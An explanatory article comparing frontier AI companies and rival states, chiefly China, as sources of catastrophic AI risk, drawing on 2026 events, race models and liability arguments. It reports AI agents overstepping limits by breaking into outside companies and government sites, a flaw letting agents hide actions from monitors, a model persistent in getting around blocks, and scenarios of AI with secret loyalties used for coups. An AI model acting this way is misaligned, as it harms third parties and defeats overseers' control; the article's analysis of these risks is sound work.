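# Comparing companies and rival nations as sources of catastrophic AI risk

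## What is being compared

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems will cause or enable harm on the scale of a whole society or of humanity, such as mass death, a war between great powers or a dictatorship that nobody can remove. A handful of companies train the most capable systems, and those at or near the top are called frontier developers. The leading ones are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and their nearest competitors are Chinese, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. People who fear a catastrophe disagree about whether it would more likely start with the frontier developers at home or with a foreign rival, usually China, that might build the most powerful systems first.

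In September 2026 this disagreement became a central issue in American politics. Over the summer OpenAI had lost control of a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), which hacked another company. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, then published an essay asking the industry to slow down. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

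Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the jobs site Indeed, made the case against the companies in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (2026). He wrote that the true threat is the creed that AI should advance as fast as possible, "not a rival nation", and called the appeal to China a "self-serving con". He sits on the board of a political committee that campaigns for AI rules. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, took the other side. He told reporters that if the country stops developing AI, "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Amodei's position is between theirs. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes him as saying that American companies can slow down only within their lead over "CCP-associated projects" (those tied to the Chinese Communist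 Party), with which his own company competes.

Hyams asks what creates the danger, while Johnson asks the slightly different question of what would happen if the United States stopped.

### Corporate and national sources

A source of risk is the actor whose decisions, if they were different, would most change the chance of a catastrophe. The source is corporate when a company's managers, board or staff make those decisions, such as which models to train, how long to test them, whether to release them and how well to protect them from theft. It is national when a state makes them, including its army, its intelligence services and, in a one-party country, the ruling party. Blame is a separate question, because the definition depends only on what would have happened had the actor chosen differently.

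*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts society-wide harms from AI along similar lines, by accountability. The sorting follows a chain of yes-or-no questions about whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, created the technology, whether its creators expected a major effect on society, whether they expected it to be dangerous, and whether they intended harm. It distinguishes creators acting for a state from others only if they intended harm, so a careless ministry and a careless start-up fall into the same category. That suits the paper's purpose, but a comparison of companies with nations has to separate the two for accidents as well as attacks, since accidents are much of what people fear from companies.

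No single actor causes some harms. Critch and Russell describe a scenario in which competing firms automate their management. Firms that keep humans in charge fall behind and close. The automated firms come to trade mostly with each other, until they form a production network that needs no human input and gradually uses up the land, water and air that people need. No single firm could have prevented this by refusing to automate, so neither label fits. Only a rule binding all the firms at once would have helped. A race between laboratories or between states can cause harm in the same way.

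### Mixed cases

China's frontier developers are hard to classify because they are companies in a one-party state. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* lists the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Because of their ties to the state, Amodei can include them in "CCP-associated projects". Under the definition, the classification depends on who made the key decision. The source is corporate, though foreign, if a Chinese start-up skips its safety tests to save money and puts a dangerous model online for anyone to download, and national if party officials order the start-up to train a model for the army. The party's power to command a laboratory does not prove that it ordered any particular decision, and the phrase "CCP-associated" does not specify whether it did.

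If officials know of a danger, have the power to stop it and choose not to, the company and the state are both sources of the risk. This standard has to apply to the United States too. President Trump wrote in September that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, in a post reproduced in TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'*. TechRadar replies that no federal AI regulation exists. But if Trump is right about the power, a decision not to use it is a national decision, and the government would be partly responsible for an American company's accident.

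A defence contract can divide decisions between a company and the state without changing who owns the company. The company decides how to train the model, and the armed forces decide how to use it. The company is the source of a failure caused by poor training, while the state is the source if a commander points a working model at the wrong target. Control over use can also be disputed. TechRadar reports that Anthropic refused to let its models serve military purposes and mass surveillance, and that the White House tried and failed to label the company a supply-chain risk to national security. Anthropic kept its veto, but a company that gave in to the same pressure would have handed the decision to the state while remaining privately owned.

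Theft is harder to attribute to one source. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies an American company's model and its government then uses the copy in a cyberattack. The foreign state is to blame, but the attack was possible only because the company built the model and failed to protect it, and improving the company's security might have been far easier than changing the rival's behavior. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect that on the current path companies will build very advanced systems before their security can keep out states, and that America's adversaries will steal those systems. They add that the US government might step in by requiring such security and helping to provide it. The most useful decisions to change are therefore those of the company and its own government before the theft, and those of the foreign state afterwards.

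The last case is a government that takes over a laboratory. Barnett and Scher describe a "US National Project", in which the US government becomes heavily involved in AI development and probably tries to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The government would hope to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. Once officials decide what to train and when to stop, the source of risk becomes national, even if the same engineers are still working on the same model. The takeover also changes which disasters are most likely.

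### Four kinds of catastrophe

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them. It can happen without anyone wanting it. The relevant actors are those who train and run the most capable systems. In 2026 these are companies, though a government project would face the same problem. Nationality also matters less than in the other cases, because a system that has escaped its developers' control obeys neither the American nor the Chinese government. This undercuts Senator Ted Cruz's remark, in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, that if there are to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese.

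Misuse is harm people do by using an AI system as a tool, for instance to make a biological weapon. It usually involves at least two actors, the user and the developer that made the tool available. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Anthropic has described users in unnamed countries who tried to get help from its model Claude with research that could aid in building bioweapons. If such an attempt succeeded, the culprit would be a user abroad, but a company in California would have decided how much help the model gives. A state can be the user or the authority that might have forbidden the release.

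War between great powers is the most clearly national of the four. Companies can contribute by building systems that frighten a rival government, but they do not command armies. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) write in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that a race between a state and a corporation could lead to neglect of safety, much as a race between states does, but seems unlikely to lead directly to armed conflict. They treat great-power war mainly as a risk factor for other disasters, because a country at war may use nuclear or biological weapons.

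Either a company or a country could seize lasting power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that almost all power ends up with a single country, company or person. Automated armies and ministries would free a dictator from relying on soldiers and officials who might disobey. The paper also describes how a small lead could become permanent. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the leader always grows faster than the others and pulls further ahead, even when everyone follows the same growth path.

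The word "authoritarian" makes people think of foreign governments, so they can easily overlook the danger from inside a company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next system and use it to gather power. Unlike an ordinary coup, this would not need many conspirators. In a passage that appears in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider AI systems with a secret loyalty to one person or group. They write that government officials or foreign adversaries could plant such a loyalty, but that the leaders of AI projects are the greatest risk. No such coup has happened. The argument rests on the leaders' access to AI systems, and it applies equally to the leaders of a state project.

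Barnett and Scher rate all four dangers under different arrangements. Two of their scenarios show what might change if the American government took development out of private hands:

| Who develops AI in the United States | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| A government project | High | Low | High | High |

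"Lock-in" is their word for a harmful order that becomes permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship. The risk of misuse is lower in the government scenario because fewer people get hold of the systems, but an arms race raises the risk of war. The risk of losing control stays high in both scenarios because, in their view, nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe. These are judgments, not measurements, and both writers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose technical governance team rejects both arrangements and wants an international halt. Neither row describes a Chinese project, so the table cannot show whether China or the companies are more dangerous. It does show that public control may be safer for some kinds of catastrophe but not others.

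The four also overlap, and one can lead to another. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a review of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which do not fit cleanly into a single category. For example, a stolen model can give a rival the means to compete, the new competition can push developers to shorten safety tests, and shorter tests can lead to loss of control.

People disagree in public partly because they count different items on this list. The L.A. Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX". Leaving out loss of control removes much of the case against the companies.

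### Likelihood, severity and influence

Asking whether companies or rival nations are the greater danger can mean asking who is more likely to cause a catastrophe, who would cause a worse one, or whose conduct a given government can change. Someone can answer "the companies" to one of these questions and "China" to another without contradiction.

In an example with invented figures, a domestic company has a 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over ten years, and a rival state has a 1 per cent chance of causing one five times as bad. The company is more likely to cause a catastrophe, but the rival accounts for more expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity (1 × 5 = 5 units, against 3 × 1 = 3). If the home government can either pass a law that halves the company's risk or pursue diplomacy that cuts the rival's by a tenth, the law would remove 1.5 units of expected harm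 and the diplomacy 0.5. A government that could do only one should pass the law, even though the company accounts for less of the expected harm.

That sum assumes that the rival carries on as before. If the rival sees the company slow down and takes more chances, so that its own risk rises from 1 to 1.3 per cent, it adds 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units and the law has achieved nothing. A government therefore needs to know the marginal risk, which is the change in total risk from changing one actor's behaviour when the others are free to respond. Johnson's argument depends on a large response. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues the opposite, that Chinese laboratories trail American ones by about six or seven months and rely on following them, so an American slowdown would slow them as well. On that view, limits on American companies would reduce the American lead but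 probably not eliminate it.

Intuitions differ most about severity. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen restate the familiar argument from the study of existential risk that an improbable disaster can still deserve attention, because a tiny chance of an enormous loss is a large expected loss. Those who fear China can apply this argument to permanent tyranny, and those who fear the companies can apply it to human extinction, which is at least as great a loss. The argument alone therefore cannot establish which is the greater risk.

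Influence over each source of risk is easier to assess, at least in outline. A government can legislate for its own companies, but with a foreign state it has to bargain, withhold something the other side needs, or threaten. Greater influence over domestic companies does not make them more dangerous. It does not follow from "we can regulate OpenAI" that "OpenAI is the main threat", or from "China would be worse" that "we should leave our companies alone". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to picturing AI risk as a roll of dice with fixed odds, and argues that the danger depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. If he is right, a government needs more than a ranking of who is most dangerous.

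### Domestic and foreign

Most of the debate is American, so "domestic" usually means American and "foreign" means Chinese. From Beijing's perspective, OpenAI and Anthropic are the foreign companies, and the United States is the rival state with the stronger systems. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say it is Euro- and US-centric to assume that American AI would carry better values than Chinese AI, but they accept that someone who assumes this could reasonably count Chinese dominance as a risk.

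Chinese commentators tend to see the two American camps as one. Experts cited in Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, say that those who want to slow down and those who refuse to stop both aim to contain China. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but Amodei did call for keeping the democracies' lead as large as possible. Concern about AI itself exists in China too. President Xi Jinping warned in June 2026 of a "loss of control", CBS News reports, but his government, like the US government, turned down calls to slow development.

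Chinese experts also direct some of their suspicion at companies. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* describes a forum in Hong Kong where Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that powerful figures with vested interests should not set the pace of AI. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University cautioned there that even frontier companies may be unable to foresee when a model will overstep its limits. The leading American and Chinese laboratories are all foreign to a government in Nairobi or Brasília, which has little power over any of them.

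## Whether commercial competition makes companies cut corners on safety

Critics of the companies do not have to assume that the managers are reckless. They argue that competition pushes even a careful company to do less for safety than it would like. The argument has four steps:

1. Safety work costs time, money or capability.
2. The company that reaches the market first gains the most.
3. A company bears only part of the loss from a catastrophe it causes.
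4. So each company does less for safety than it would if its rivals also held back.

The companies accept that safety has a cost. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman said in September that shifting the focus to safety would have a cost, but one worth paying. Part of the cost is labor. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is now moving more than 100 others.

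Making a model safer can also make it less capable. OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). An agent that keeps trying when it is blocked will finish more tasks, but it is also more likely to get around the block in a way nobody has authorized.

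A company that releases a model late loses sales to competitors that release earlier. Being first may bring a second advantage in AI, because current models help build the next ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that this process, called recursive self-improvement, has made AI advance much faster since about the summer of 2026. If he is right, a company that is three months ahead can use its better model to pull further ahead, so each week it spends on safety loses it some of that lead as well as a week of sales.

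Together these pressures create what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies would each rather both slow down than both hurry, but each gains by hurrying whatever the other does, so both hurry. The Council on Foreign Relations describes OpenAI and Anthropic as being in this position, with neither wanting to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage.

### Who pays for a catastrophe

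A company that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would have a reason to take every precaution worth its price. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, defines the right amount of care as the point where a further precaution costs as much as it benefits society. Liability law is supposed to push companies towards that point, but it fails when the damage is more than the company can pay.

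Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and its next model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $10 billion. A safety program that costs $30 billion and halves the risk would reduce the expected damage by $100 billion but the company's expected loss by only $5 billion, so a company that considered only its own finances would reject it. The damage figures are invented, but the company's size is realistic, since Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

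Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it doesn't have enough money to pay the damages a court orders. Limited liability also protects its shareholders, who can lose their investment but not their houses or savings. Trout adds that hoping for a government rescue can make a company even less cautious.

Insurance could remove some of the incentive to cut corners. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect companies, charge more for risky conduct and refuse to cover careless ones. But insurers typically exclude catastrophic risks from their policies. They base prices on past losses, and there is no record of AI catastrophes. The losses from one event could also exceed all the premiums an insurer has collected.

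Trout therefore wants the law to require the major developers to buy catastrophe cover, ideally from a mutual insurer, which its policyholders own jointly. The law would also stop them from meeting the requirement through an insurer owned by the company it covers. Trout's employer underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in the question, though he says it did not pay for the research. He accepts that insurance can make things worse, because insured people may take less care and insurers sometimes set prices too low to win customers.

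No payout could compensate for human extinction, so liability and insurance can help only by changing what companies do beforehand. The managers would die too, which gives them a strong personal reason to be careful. But their own lives are a tiny part of the loss, and a manager who believes a rival would cause the same disaster anyway sees little to gain from holding back.

Amodei wants to keep existing liability law and says that obeying AI regulations should not excuse a company that failed to take reasonable care. He does not think liability is enough by itself. The newsletter writer thezvi often criticizes Amodei in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but agrees with him on both points.

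### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the argument into a small mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so a less capable team can still win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

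A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here *e* stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, *µ*, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score, which is half the range of skill if *µ* is 2 but only a tenth if *µ* is 10.

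The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. Take the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of watching an equally safe rival win is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*. The expected gain is therefore *εse*/*µ*.
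- In the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

The expected gain from a slightly better score equals the expected loss from carelessness when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and the teams choose complete safety if that number is 1 or more. With *µ* = 2 and full enmity, two teams take every precaution and the risk of disaster is zero. Five teams choose a safety level of 2/5, so the risk is 60 per cent. An extra competitor makes each team less likely to win. Because a team's own precautions matter only if it wins, it then expects to lose less by being careless, while the gain from a slightly better score stays the same.

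The equilibrium changes when the teams have more information. If each knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams gamble more. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the best team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second-best divided by *e*, again up to 1. With *µ* = 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

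| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Making capabilities public can increase the danger, because a leader can then see how close its nearest rival is. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1, which means a team considers losing as bad as a disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the rival would be willing to drop its own below 0.3 to win. The leader can be sure of staying ahead only if it lowers its own safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster is then 80 per cent. At this level of enmity, a leader can choose complete safety without risking being overtaken only if its lead is at least one point. That happens a quarter of the time with two teams and about one time in 32 with five.

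More information can also lower the risk. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if each knows every team's capability. Adding teams can also lower the risk in one situation, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *µ* = 8 and full enmity, the risk falls from 2.1 per cent with two teams to 1.6 per cent with five, because only weak teams cut corners on safety in that case and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

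When the paper appeared, Armstrong and his colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to the case of total ignorance, since nobody knew how hard powerful AI would be to build. AI companies in 2026 know much more about each other. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it announced that the system had beaten Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. In the paper's model, the leader takes the fewest precautions when competitors are well informed about each other and the lead is small.

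The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for real companies. The model has a single race with a single prize, while real companies release one AI system after another and a runner-up can still earn billions. It also leaves out customers who might avoid an unsafe product.

In one respect, though, the model is more favorable to companies than the verbal argument. It assumes that a disaster would wipe out everything the winning team hoped to gain, and competition still reduces safety. Limited liability would reduce safety further.

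Enmity (*e*) is the easiest number to change. Most executives would presumably consider losing a market less bad than a disaster, so *e* may be well below 1 for ordinary commercial rivals. With five ignorant teams, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent. Armstrong and his colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

### Signs of cut corners

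Several events in 2026 show companies taking too few precautions. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins at outside companies or organizations by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The Google, Meta and Anthropic cases came to light in connection with tests of the models. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" that let its model reach the internet. Blocking internet access during a test costs little compared with training a model, so even a less wealthy company could have afforded this precaution.

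Google's break-ins happened in May, but the company did not report them until September, after questions from the *Wall Street Journal*. Other companies running similar tests could have used the warning during the summer.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, also found weaknesses at OpenAI in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of the flaws to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards. The reviewers had not verified the fixes when they published on October 22, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models.

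Anthropic found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems after it began giving security more attention, and it says it has fixed them. AI tools can now find flaws that human engineers would have missed, so the number does not prove years of neglect. Amodei says it is typical of what such tools are finding across the industry. Still, the number suggests that much work remained until the company assigned more people to security.

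All of this shows weak precautions, but it does not establish that competition caused them. A monopoly working with a new technology could also set up a test badly. The effect of competition is easier to see in how companies treat outside evaluators. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised evaluators the same kind of access as employees. According to thezvi, the evaluators have received less, partly because the companies have intellectual property to hide. A company without rivals would have much less reason to hide it.

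Competition also affects how fast dangerous capabilities spread. On September 1, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that by late October a cheaper model at the same level, GPT-6.1 Terra, was available to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, and to developers at half the price of its predecessor. OpenAI says that Terra keeps the protections it built for Astra, so the release does not show that the company skipped a safeguard. But a capability in OpenAI's highest category reached the mass market in only about two months, and the protections now have to hold against far more users.

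Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". He is in a good position to know, and the admission reflects badly on his own company. But he also has an interest in saying so, since he is asking the government to restrain his competitors along with Anthropic.

### When safety pays

Safety is only partly a cost to companies, because customers pay for some kinds of it. A business that lets an AI agent handle its invoices wants the agent to follow instructions and admit when it is stuck. OpenAI advertises Terra on these grounds, saying the model is more likely than the previous Terra to stay within its task and be honest about its limitations. On OpenAI's own collection of prompts designed to cause mistakes, the error rate at the lowest effort setting fell from 53.6 to 16.7 per cent. Competition for customers probably contributed to that improvement.

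The market is much less useful against rare catastrophes. Trout distinguishes product accidents, which harm the buyer, from non-product accidents, which harm outsiders. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer can take future business elsewhere. If a criminal uses a model to make a disease, the people who fall ill may never have heard of the company, and its other customers have received the service they paid for.

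Customers would also find it hard to judge such a risk, even if they cared about it. Two models may perform equally well in everyday use while one is ten times as likely to cause a disaster. Trout concludes that market pressure is too weak to prevent catastrophic accidents of this kind, and that overconfidence and other biases do the most harm in these cases.

Amodei believes that competition can improve safety more generally. He describes a "race to the top" in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market pressure leads the others to copy it. His main example is hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

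This is his own account of his company's success, but there was a public example in September. Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported on September 12 that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Even if the evaluators' access has been incomplete, Anthropic's main rival made the same promise without a law requiring it.

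Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. A company has the most influence over its rivals when it is ahead, but getting ahead speeds up the whole field. This is the central flaw according to thezvi, because Anthropic's success encourages its rivals to race harder towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, which he considers badly inadequate. A shared standard reduces the danger only if it improves faster than the models become dangerous.

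A race to the top also works better for some safety measures than for others. A company that lets in evaluators gives up some privacy and takes on some inconvenience, but it need not delay a product. A company that slows down for a long time loses market position, so each company wants the others to slow down too. Competition law makes it hard for them to agree to do so, because it is meant to stop rivals from jointly holding back what they sell. Constantin reports that Amodei has asked for a waiver. Even with permission, the companies would have to agree on terms, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find this difficult.

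### The stops of 2026

Several companies stopped on their own in 2026, which counts against the argument that competition leaves them no choice. How much it counts depends partly on whether they stopped before or after something had gone wrong.

OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the breach had forced the pause. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

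Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that Claude had hacked three organizations. A month later, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments (simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and reward) for several weeks and had halted outside tests of Claude's hacking abilities.

Meta delayed its Muse model for safety and security reasons. According to the news site ETV Bharat, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the delay in September while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. KTVU reported that Muse broke into another company on August 5, so Meta too already had a warning when he spoke.

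Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who helped found a nonprofit for AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were "a good first step." But he wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, and he thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company had also disclosed that agents had entered government websites without permission. It paused training of its most capable models, cut off their internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of the closed environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. Training restarted on October 1, less than two weeks after the pause began.

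OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra that month was different, because the company acted before the public could use the model. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI was unhappy with how well the model stayed within its authorization and how it reported its work to the user. These are safety problems, but a business customer would complain about them too, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to delay. It went on to sell the smaller Terra model from the same generation in October, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after announcing the delay.

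The best evidence against the argument came on November 30, when Anthropic said it had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would use the time to protect its models from theft and improve their behavior. Rumors spread that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had not confirmed them and that some experts doubted them. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays".

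The delay will last at least six weeks, and Amodei said it could last longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Smaller research projects continue. Amodei considers six weeks substantial in an industry where the leaders are only months apart. But a company can probably delay a model by six weeks without losing its place, and Anthropic had just raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public. OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails the same day (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

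Investors did not punish the decision. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the November announcement. In September, AI shares had fallen when the industry's leaders called for a slowdown, and the Council on Foreign Relations saw the market as a strong incentive to keep going. In November, however, investors may have been responding to Anthropic's technology rather than its caution. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Claude was helping Anthropic to replace outside software with its own, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and other software companies fell as investors noticed this.

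Companies can stop, sometimes before any harm occurs, but their stops have been short. The argument also depends on how much more they would do if their rivals were held back too, which is harder to observe. Anthropic's position gives a rough indication. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one, so that human researchers have time to study it. On its own, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days.

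Amodei calls the shorter wait a first step, so some of the difference may be ordinary caution about an untested rule. But researchers need the same amount of time to understand a new model whether or not OpenAI also waits. If they need 60 days, a company that waits only 14 days most likely does so because its rivals would use the other 46 to overtake it.

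## Safeguards removed by companies, governments and users

A safeguard is a technical measure, rule or public commitment meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Removing a safeguard can mean that a company weakens its own promises, a government presses a company to drop its limits, or users strip the protections out of a model they downloaded. A different actor makes the decision in each case, so evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

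### Anthropic's promise to pause

Frontier developers publish policies that set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require such documents, but the companies still decide most of what goes into them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes the company's original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

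Anthropic named dangerous abilities in advance, tested new models for them, and specified the protections that models with those abilities would need. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), one such ability was significantly helping someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a biological or nuclear weapon. A model that could do this needed protections against persistent misuse and against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers.

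If Anthropic could not provide the required safeguards at once, it had to find an equally effective stopgap. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model from customers or, if the problem was theft, delete the model's trained parameters. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the protections against theft were ready.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, ended that promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. It says it cannot commit to meeting the industry-wide standard alone.

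| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safeguards are not ready | Equally strong stopgaps, or withdraw the model and pause training of stronger ones | No general duty to pause; Anthropic must explain why the benefits justify the risk |
| A rival is less careful | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must admit the overall risk and press for regulation | Anthropic may cite the rival's risk, but must publish the comparison |
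| Anthropic is clearly ahead | No special rule | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead |
| Regular publications | Summaries of its safety assessments when it releases a model | A risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals |

In a separate post, Anthropic (2026) attributed the change partly to the difficulty of measuring risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that the strongest protections would be very hard, and perhaps impossible, for one company to provide without collective action. It cited the research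 organization RAND's conclusion that security against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The policy gives competition as the main reason for dropping the promise. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, Anthropic argues, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet. Anthropic therefore gave up the promise because it expected to be at a disadvantage, before any rival had put it at one. The argument also assumes that other companies would keep up their speed if Anthropic paused. That is less certain if they depend on copying the leader, as ChinaTalk argues Chinese laboratories do.

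Anthropic kept the protections it had already put in place. It says they were feasible at a reasonable cost and that it will maintain or improve them. But it dropped its commitment to protections for future, more dangerous models. Those protections would have cost far more.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy its most significant update yet. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust safety promises from any laboratory. According to thezvi, many expect Anthropic to make some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans.

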